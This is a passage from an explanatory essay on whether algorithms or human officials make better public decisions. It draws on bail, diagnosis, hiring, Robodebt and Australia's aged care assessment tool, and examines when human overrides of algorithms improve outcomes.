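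The result also depends on how error is measured. Squaring counts one large error as worse than several small ones, and an hour too many as just as bad as an hour too few. If the council counted only the hours that people go without, the average error per resident would be 1.6 hours for the assessors and 3 for the algorithm. A council that cares mainly about unmet need should therefore prefer the assessors, despite their larger mean squared error.

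The council could also reduce the noise without an algorithm. If two assessors judged each resident independently and the council averaged their answers, the mean squared error would fall from 16 to 8, below the algorithm's 9. Assessment would cost roughly twice as much, and the gain would be smaller if the assessors shared the same training and habits. Still, a fair test of an algorithm should compare it with better-organised people as well as people working alone.

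Adding three hours to every award would remove the algorithm's error, but the council would have to know that people need ten hours. As Hai-Jew explains, an office can measure noise by collecting several judgements of the same case, without knowing the true answer. It can't measure bias that way. An algorithm therefore removes noise, which is easier to measure, and may leave a bias that nobody has noticed.

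Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein say that the error equation doesn't apply to evaluative judgements, because these have no true value to compare with. If two arts panels score the same puppet theatre at 40 and 80, the theatre could fairly complain that this noise made its grant depend on luck. But nobody could show that a formula's score of 60 was more accurate. For arts funding, then, noise supports the argument about fairness much more than the one about accuracy.

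### Combining the evidence

The care algorithm's smaller mean squared error was an assumption in the example, but psychologists have spent decades comparing real formulas with real professionals. In 1954, Meehl concluded from only about twenty studies that statistical prediction had the better record. In one of these studies, 14 counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after interviewing them and reading their files. A formula that used only school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the counsellors.

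*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, compared predictions by professionals and formulas in 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. The professionals' experience made little difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview.

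Part of the explanation is again consistency. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 by fitting a simple formula to each of 29 clinicians' diagnoses, to imitate how that clinician weighed test scores. The formula was usually more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It had no extra information, but it applied the same weights every time. So some of what feels like subtle judgement of an individual case is random inconsistency.

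People's futures are hard to predict, even with models. Hai-Jew quotes the book's conclusion that models are "consistently better than people, but not much better". Much of what will happen to a person can't be predicted from the facts in their file, however those facts are combined. In hiring, for example, human judges' predictions have an average correlation of 0.28 with later performance. A judge with that correlation would pick the better of two candidates about 59 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a coin toss.

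A modest improvement can matter a great deal when an office makes thousands of decisions. The best-known example is bail, where a US judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on several years of New York City cases to predict which defendants would break the terms of their release.

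Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. The researchers dealt with this problem partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail, riskiest first, until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. They could then compare the algorithm's choices with those of the stricter judges, whose defendants were similar on average.

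In one of the study's policy simulations, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Such a reduction in jailing would let many people keep jobs and homes they might otherwise lose while waiting for trial.

Judges in bail cases differed in strictness, but the strict ones didn't concentrate on the riskiest defendants. Sunstein explains in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) that judges did especially badly with the highest-risk defendants because they put too much weight on the current charge. Someone with a long record of missed court dates may look safe if the latest charge is minor. The judges share this bias, so averaging several judges' opinions would not remove it. The algorithm's advantage therefore comes from better use of evidence as well as from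 consistency.

### Diagnosis and hiring since 2025

The "not much better" verdict is out of date for some tasks. Microsoft announced one of the clearest results in October 2026, in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Its system, MAI-DxO, gets a general AI model to act as a panel of doctors. The system chooses what to ask and examine, then orders tests and revises its hypotheses as results come in, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Earlier medical systems mostly received all the information at once.

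Microsoft's diagnostic AI was right on 83.2 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1 per cent for generalist physicians, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency department cases, it scored 80.3 per cent and the physicians scored 46.8 per cent. The tests it ordered would also have cost between a third and a half as much as the physicians' tests.

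Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, got 78.9 per cent of the difficult cases right. Microsoft's panel added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost by about $3,000 a case. In diagnosis, at least, the case for following general AI models can now rest on direct evidence about them rather than on the record of fixed formulas.

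The size of the gap also depends on the kind of question. A diagnosis concerns something already true of the patient, which the right tests can reveal, while a bail decision concerns something that hasn't happened yet. A more capable model can therefore get much closer to a perfect score on diagnosis than on bail.

The result depends on which people the system is compared with. UA.News notes that specialists or medical teams usually handle such complex cases, and the study included neither. In an earlier version of the research, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the system was four times as accurate as the doctors, who could not use reference materials. In the 2026 study, where doctors could look things up, it was a little over twice as accurate. Other things changed between the studies, but the lack of reference materials probably explains some of the original gap.

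Practice may differ from the simulation too. The system and the doctors questioned a separate AI program instead of a patient, and it answered from a case record that other doctors had already compiled. Real patients forget symptoms or play them down, and somebody has to notice. This could make the system less accurate, though it's unclear whether it would affect the system more than the doctors. Microsoft plans to test the system with consenting patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, alongside their usual treatment.

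In a hiring field experiment described in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The experiment covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025). Human recruiters made the hiring decision in every group.

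AI interviews raised job offers by 12 per cent, job starts by 18 per cent and 30-day retention by 17 per cent across the whole pool of applicants, according to the study's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had expected them to do worse. Starts and retention rose by nearly the same amount, so the people who started were about as likely to stay as before. The firm benefited by finding more suitable people, with no decline in their productivity. Jabarian and Henkel link this to lower noise. The AI interviews were more structured and consistent, but still adapted to each applicant, and they collected more information relevant to the job.

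Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, isolated the value of that information. All 1,108 applicants in their first experiment had completed an AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting report. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen it then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Of those chosen with the report, 46 per cent passed, against 29 per cent of the others, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 34 percentage points. Two of the researchers work for micro1, which makes the interview system.

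In the second experiment, about 75 per cent of those invited to the 30-to-40-minute AI interview never completed it. Aka and colleagues point out that these interviews shift the burden of screening from firms to job seekers.

Both studies support using AI to gather evidence, but neither tested letting it make the final decision. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, likewise notes that the field studies it covers don't establish that less human discretion is always better.

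### What the data record

All these comparisons treat some recorded outcome as the right answer. If the record doesn't measure what matters, an algorithm can predict it accurately and still decide badly. In the study by Aka and colleagues, a good candidate is one who passes an interview with a hiring manager. The interview result is also a noisy human judgement, and the study doesn't track candidates after they are hired.

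The bail study's main analysis measured failure to appear in court, because New York law told judges to consider only the risk of flight. Judges may also care about violence or racial inequality, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked those outcomes too. In their simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities. These results answer much of the objection about what judges value, but they don't fully answer the worry about data, since records of crime depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest.

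*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) documents a clearer failure. US hospitals used the algorithm to select patients for extra care. It accurately predicted future medical costs for both Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients as needing less help. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

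In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) distinguishes two ways discrimination can enter an algorithm. It may be reflected in the facts the algorithm uses or in the outcome it predicts. The hospital algorithm had the second problem, which better prediction would not have fixed. The council's care algorithm might have had the same problem. If its designers trained it on the hours residents received during years of tight budgets, it could have learned to award the 7 hours people got rather than the 10 they needed.

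Benefits agencies learn about errors mainly in the claims they investigate. An agency that used to investigate mostly single parents will have found most errors among them, and a model trained on those records may recommend investigating more single parents. The bail researchers could partly work around a similar gap in their data because cases reached judges almost at random. An agency could get comparable data by investigating a small random sample of all claims.

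### Robodebt

An office can also apply a bad rule consistently without any predictive model. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services compared people's reported earnings with their annual income in tax records. Entitlement depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records gave only a yearly total. The scheme divided that total by the number of fortnights and treated the average as the person's actual earnings in each one.

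This is called income averaging, and a simplified example with invented rates shows how it goes wrong. A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. For the other 13 fortnights she has no work and correctly receives the full benefit of A$600. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, someone earning A$1,000 should get only A$200. The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights, and she gets a demand for A$5,200 that she doesn't owe.

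Income averaging is accurate for anyone who earns the same amount all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that steady earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Robodebt's errors therefore fell mainly on people in irregular work, who were among those most likely to need benefits.

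The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a passage the prime minister quoted in his statement on the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

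IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Commission considered the removal of people from the process a key factor in the harm. Before the scheme, a mismatch with tax records could prompt officials to look for payslips. Robodebt treated the mismatch as evidence of a debt and left people to prove otherwise, sometimes years later.

Inconsistent officials would have let some people off, but random leniency would have spared people who owed money as often as people who didn't. Checking the payslips would have helped, because they are better evidence. An office could build that check into an automated process, for example by barring the process from issuing a debt until it had fortnightly earnings. The Commission accepted that automation done well could make public services faster, cheaper and more accessible. It recommended a consistent legal framework for automated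 decisions and a body to monitor and audit them.

People also chose the averaging rule and defended it. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme was heavily criticised in public by the end of 2016, yet continued until November 2019. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence that officials decide better than algorithms. It more strongly supports the view that a uniform rule makes a human mistake more dangerous, because one wrong decision at the top can affect hundreds of thousands of people before anyone below can correct it.

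### Whether a formula's bias is easier to correct

Defenders of algorithms reply that a formula's bias is at least easier to find and remove than a person's. An auditor can submit the same file twice, changing only the applicant's sex or postcode, to see whether the output changes, and can repeat the test ten thousand times. A human assessor would soon recognise the file, and could sincerely give reasons that have little to do with what influenced him. Once the auditor finds a bias, the formula's designers can correct it for every future case, whereas retraining a thousand assessors takes years and may not work.

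The hospital algorithm supports this reply. Its developer worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84 per cent. It's hard to think of training for doctors that has achieved a similar reduction so quickly.

An auditor doesn't always need to see inside the system either. Aka and colleagues couldn't see the internal workings of the proprietary scoring method they studied, but they had an independent expert assess 60 recorded interviews. The expert agreed with 96.1 per cent of the system's judgements about whether a candidate had shown any proficiency in a skill. An auditor still needs access to the recordings and a trustworthy standard for comparison. In the care example, she would learn nothing by changing the name on a file, because the algorithm gives everyone the same 7 hours. She would have to find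 out independently how much care people need.

In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that officials should ask, for each use, whether an algorithm would demonstrably improve on current practice. By that standard, the argument from consistency and evidence is strong for bail predictions and many diagnoses, where researchers can check the outcome, but much weaker for arts grants, where there may be no right answer.

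Finding a bias also doesn't guarantee that anyone will remove it. The error in Robodebt was simple enough for a student to spot by comparing a debt notice with her payslips. Community Legal Centres Australia reports that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme was running, but the government kept using it. The uniformity of the rule did make the mistake easier to undo, because officials could identify the debts that depended on averaging. In 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$721 million to some 373,000 people.

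## Whether a human power to override improves decisions

After Robodebt, the obvious remedy for a wrong output is a person with the power to change it. The reasoning is short:

- Every algorithm gets some cases wrong.
- A person who reviews its outputs will recognise some of those mistakes.
- Therefore letting that person override the algorithm will leave fewer mistakes.

Both premises are usually true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the reviewer will also change some outputs that were right. She helps only if she corrects wrong outputs more often than she changes right ones.

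### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a benefits agency uses an algorithm to decide whether claimants qualify, and the algorithm is right in 850 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer checks all 1,000 and overrides 100. Because each decision is yes or no, every override either corrects a mistake or creates one.

If her overrides fall at random, about 85 of them will hit right answers and 15 will hit wrong ones. The agency ends up with 850 − 85 + 15 = 780 right decisions. If 60 of the 100 hit real errors, it ends up with 850 − 40 + 60 = 870. In general, if she makes k overrides and c of them are corrections, the number of right decisions changes by:

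c − (k − c) = 2c − k

This is positive only when more than half of her overrides are corrections.

Suppose an algorithm gets 850 of 1,000 cases right and a reviewer can override it. Because only 15 per cent of its answers are wrong, she has to pick out errors more than three times as often as random selection would to improve the result. She can do this even if she is worse than the algorithm overall. Someone who would get only 700 cases right alone can still raise the total above 850 if she steps in only where she knows something the algorithm doesn't.

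A reviewer who improves on a mediocre algorithm's decisions can make a better algorithm's decisions worse. The reviewer with 60 corrections caught 40 per cent of the algorithm's 150 errors and wrongly overturned about 4.7 per cent of its 850 right answers. If the agency buys an algorithm that is right in 950 cases and her rates stay the same, she will correct 20 of its 50 errors but wrongly overturn about 45 of its right answers. The number of right decisions then falls from 950 to about 925. An agency would therefore need to test its reviewers again after upgrading its algorithm.

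The rule of one half applies when both mistakes are equally bad. Suppose instead that wrongly refusing a claimant is four times as bad as wrongly paying one, and the reviewer only turns refusals into payments. Each correction then prevents 4 units of harm and each mistaken override causes 1, so she does more good than harm if more than one in five of her overrides are corrections. The same threshold, N / (N + F), applied to the fishing subsidy.

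When a decision has more than two possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another. If a resident needs the fifth level of care and the algorithm awards the third, a reviewer who changes it to the fourth is still wrong but has halved the error. An office making such decisions has to measure the size of its mistakes as well as count them.

### Judges who overrule risk scores

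Bail is again the best-studied case. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges who override a risk algorithm's recommendation use information it lacks or reintroduce human error. Like the study by Kleinberg and colleagues, it relies on the near-random assignment of cases to judges.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and reacted less to dramatic events.

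A court could respond by giving the power to override only to judges who use it well, but identifying them would take a lot of data. A judge whose overrides are right half the time, and so add nothing, has about a one in four chance of getting at least 12 out of 20 right. If the court had only a few dozen overrides from each judge, it would give the power to some lucky judges along with the good ones.

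Algorithms don't always make better decisions than judges. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw a risk score in some cases and not in others. Seeing the score did not make their cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judges with the score or a large language model would have made the decisions worse. The Dane County score is a simple points system, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues used a machine-learning model with much more data. The two results are therefore compatible, but a court can't assume that its own algorithm is as good as the one Kleinberg and colleagues used.

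Judges also depart from scores for reasons other than accuracy. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a sentencing study by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), which found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges would deviate from the algorithm's advice. Young offenders reoffend more often, but many people think youth is a reason for mercy. A judge who is lenient with a 19-year-old with a high score may be pursuing an aim that the score leaves out, so her decision is not necessarily an error.

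The same discretion that let judges be lenient to young defendants also let them give Black defendants longer sentences, which the review suggests may reflect bias against members of another group. The effect of race is much harder to defend than leniency toward the young. A legislature that wants courts to be lenient to young people can write that into the rule, so that it is public and applies to every young defendant.

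### Combining people and models

Bail judges might be unusual, since they work quickly and seldom learn how a case turned out. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) covered a much wider range of tasks by gathering 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

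On average, people and algorithms together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was small but clear, at 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them tended to produce losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did better, the combination outperformed both. In one experiment on identifying birds from photographs, people got 81 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Where the AI did better, adding people usually worsened performance. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 per cent right, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent.

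One explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. People who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one also can't tell which of the AI's verdicts are wrong. If so, an override works best when the staff using it are already good at the task, which is also when they least need the algorithm.

The models in those experiments are now old, but the pattern persists in newer work. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged, with a model's help, whether statements were lies. Those whose model was right 90 per cent of the time judged 76 per cent of statements correctly. They would have scored about 89 per cent by accepting every prediction, so they rejected many more correct predictions than incorrect ones. Telling participants how accurate and confident the model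 was did not close the gap.

A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar pattern among doctors. Fifty physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, barely above the 74 per cent for those who couldn't, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. However, the physicians chose what to ask the model, and many had little practice with it, so training might have helped.

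The override's effect on accuracy therefore depends on what it is compared with. Green and Chen (2019), also summarised in *Man and machine*, found that people who saw an algorithm's risk assessment predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. An office that has always relied on people could report this arrangement as an improvement, while one that already follows the algorithm would see it as a step backwards.

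### Automation bias and selective adherence

Reviewers can also err through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own evidence should have made them doubt it. This bias can cause them to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to act on a false alarm.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated the first kind in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid and some without. Everyone had the same gauges, which were always accurate. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it missed the event 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the students without it.

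Wrong recommendations can mislead even experienced experts. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. The radiologists could see the image each time, so they had more to check the suggestion against than most officials have when they review a score.

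Training people to use AI may not be enough for them to catch its mistakes. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six cases and a chatbot's advice to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. The group that got sound advice throughout scored about 85 per cent, while the group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73 per cent.

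The evidence from public administration is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with more than 2,800 participants in total. Participants decided whether to keep a teacher on after receiving a prediction of the teacher's performance and other information that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In some offices, apparent over-trust in algorithms may therefore reflect how people treat advice in general.

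The second experiment tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to act on a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, regardless of the advice's source. Civil servants in the third experiment showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran that experiment soon after the Dutch benefits scandal and suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, an effect that could fade.

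Selective adherence can make outcomes unfair even when the algorithm is fair. Suppose an algorithm wrongly flags the same share of Dutch-born and foreign-born claimants, but officials dismiss half of the false flags against Dutch-born claimants and only a tenth of those against foreign-born claimants. Foreign-born claimants will then be wrongly investigated at 1.8 times the rate of Dutch-born claimants, and an audit of the algorithm alone would not detect the disparity.

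People can also distrust algorithms too much. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, reviews earlier findings of "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake discount its forecasts even when they are still better than the human alternative. A reviewer can therefore be too trusting for months and then too sceptical after one memorable failure. Telling her to override more often, or less often, would not fix this, because she cannot tell good outputs from bad ones.

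Most of these experiments were short, and people's habits may change as they get used to a system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that would capture any such changes.

### When a person adds something

Meehl, who did much to establish the case for formulas, also gave the best-known example of a justified override. A formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The injury is decisive, but too rare for the formula's designers to have included it.

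In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl noted that clinicians who could depart from a formula tended to find too many exceptions. An official may likewise see a claimant's unusual hobby or nervous manner as grounds for an exception, without any evidence that it predicts anything.

Some private information does improve decisions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault caused the county's risk tool to show some wrong scores. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The caller's account and the family's records gave them an independent view of the case.

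In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't use. The history improved diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own opinions, even though both came from the same X-ray. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, it is usually better to assign each case to either the AI or a radiologist than to have a radiologist review the AI's answer.

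Sudden change is another reason to override a model, since a model that has learned from the past will miss it. Company sales forecasts provide unusually good evidence on whether overriding helps, because they can always be checked against actual sales. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose staff could adjust a statistical forecast. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, probably because staff made them when they knew about something specific, such as a promotion. Small adjustments often reduced accuracy, and upward adjustments helped much less often than downward ones, which suggests that staff were too optimistic.

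Based on these findings, an office's rules on overrides could require the reviewer to name a fact that the algorithm didn't have, and could forbid small changes based on a general impression. The office could also check the results. A sales department can do this every month, but a benefits agency can do it only if it makes a special effort to learn what happened to people.

### Human oversight as a policy

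Few governments ask for such evidence before they rely on human oversight. Ben Green, who also worked on the 2019 experiments, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for, as the experiments on overrides and automation bias suggest. He also argues that the policies make governments more comfortable with faulty algorithms, because having a reviewer seems to deal with the faults. The reviewer can then be blamed for a system she had no real way to control.

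Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before using one. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

A weak overseer may still be better than none, even though the objection about false comfort is persuasive. Green's evidence comes mainly from typical cases, where overrides often do harm. Allegheny's staff were useful when the tool broke down, and an agency can't predict when that will happen. A power to override might therefore be worth keeping as insurance, even if it slightly lowers accuracy in an ordinary year. How much accuracy to give up depends on how bad a breakdown would be and whether an audit would catch it sooner.

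### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Australia recently did the opposite and forbade most overrides in a large public service, subsidised home help for older people. An assessor interviews applicants and records their answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), one algorithm then uses the answers to set each applicant's funding level and another sets their priority in the queue.

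The home care programme, Support at Home, has eight funding levels, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can change funding by about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to an analysis in the Hindustan Times, *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

The tool is closer to a funder's points table than to a chatbot. The audit office, in ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, describes it as a rules-based algorithm, and the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told parliament that the system contains no artificial intelligence. Internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe how it sets a funding level:

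1. It identifies what the person can and can't do, using answers that may include results from up to 11 clinically validated tests.
2. It assesses how well the person's existing help meets those needs.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar needs.

Published rules set out the first two steps. In an October 2025 email, an official acknowledged that the rules did not include the equations behind the third, but thought that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was not a "black box".

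Since 1 November 2025, an assessor who recommends ongoing home support has had to accept the level the algorithm produces. The department tells assessors not to use the override function to change that level, for example from 3 to 4. They may still override the result to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care. The rule has no exception for First Nations people, although the department tells assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests.

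For ongoing home support, no one can override the algorithm's decision, although an official called an assessment delegate formally makes it. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the independent senator David Pocock asked at a Senate hearing what the delegate was for. Julia Atkinson of the department replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. On her account, the human decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers describe the older person accurately.

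Assessors can also write free-text notes. The algorithm doesn't use them, but assessors draw on them when they write the person's support plan. An assessor would record a broken leg in these notes, so the system collects the kind of information that can justify an override but prevents it from affecting the funding.

### The government's reasons

The department defends its system by pointing to noise in human decisions. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the hearing that under the old system people with similar clinical needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of home care packages at the highest level, but as many as 60 per cent in some jurisdictions. Pugh also cited A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

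The first figure is good evidence of inconsistency, since differences in need are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The second is weaker evidence, because people may leave money unspent if no carer is available or if they are saving it for when they get worse.

Neither figure shows that the algorithm gives people the right amount of support. According to the analysis in the Hindustan Times, the ideal check would be to see what care people with different needs receive and whether it produces good results. The analysis found no public evidence that the government had done this. Instead, experts had estimated how much support each set of answers called for. The analysis also warned that the algorithm's awards might be systematically lower than those of experts, which would be the same kind of bias as in the invented council's 7-hour care packages.

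The consultancy Taylor Fry warned the government about moving too fast. The government had hired it to review data from 22,002 assessments, collected in a trial that began in April 2023. Taylor Fry's report, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released, is mainly about whether the data were good enough for a system that would run alongside human funding assessments. The consultants thought it prudent to run such a system for a period without letting it affect funding. They explicitly left open whether it would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

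### Complaints and reviews

A person who disagrees with the result has 28 days to ask the department for a review. By the time of the Senate hearing, the department had registered about 800 requests under the new law. It had completed 181 reviews and changed the decision in 24 of them, or 13 per cent. Brown reports in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* that requests had passed 1,000 by July 2026.

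The 13 per cent is an unreliable estimate of the algorithm's error rate. People who ask for a review probably have stronger grounds than most, which would make the figure too high. But many people with a wrong result never complain, and they often don't know the reasoning behind it. If reviewers have to apply the same criteria as the algorithm, they can correct a wrong answer in the questionnaire but not a flaw in the criteria.

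Some individual cases in Australian aged care look bad. Scarr's *Senate Speech* describes a person with motor neurone disease, which is progressive and fatal, who asked for more support and was offered less. Social Mag describes a mother with a progressive neurological illness who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the assessment tool among the problems that too often speed up older people's decline.

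These cases are good evidence that the tool can fail people badly, but weak evidence of how often it does. The department says that assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that volume, a system that was wrong in only 1 per cent of cases would produce more than 2,000 wrong results a year.

### The override bill

On 2 July 2026, the Senate passed a bill to restore the human override, with only the governing Labor party voting against it. The bill would have let qualified assessors change a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority, according to Aged Care Insite. HelloCare (2026) reported that it would also have required decision notices to explain how the tool was used and given people assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment. But Labor had enough votes to block the bill in the House of Representatives, and Brown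 reported that it would not pass.

The bill's override was meant for people whose needs the tool had underestimated, so it would only have increased care. This makes sense if leaving someone without care is much worse than giving them too much, because the overrides could then do good even if fewer than half corrected a mistake. They would also raise the total cost. Where money or carers are limited, extra help for one person can mean a longer wait for another, and more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026.

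Rae said the bill would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lead to waits of around five months. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated. About 390,000 people had ongoing packages at the time, so A$6 billion is roughly A$15,000 for each of them. If that were a yearly cost, assessors would have to raise nearly everyone by at least one level, and often more. The estimate is more plausible as a total over many years.

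On the day of the vote, Rae promised a narrower remedy that would let delegates refer a case to the head of the department, who could then use discretion. He expected this to affect only a small number of people whose needs the tool didn't capture well. The government had already allowed delegates to send an assessment back to the assessor if they found an error.

### The Ombudsman's report and the Senate inquiry

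The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one on explaining automated decisions and making them open to review, and the other on having a body to audit them.

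The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* also quotes him as saying that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework ...".

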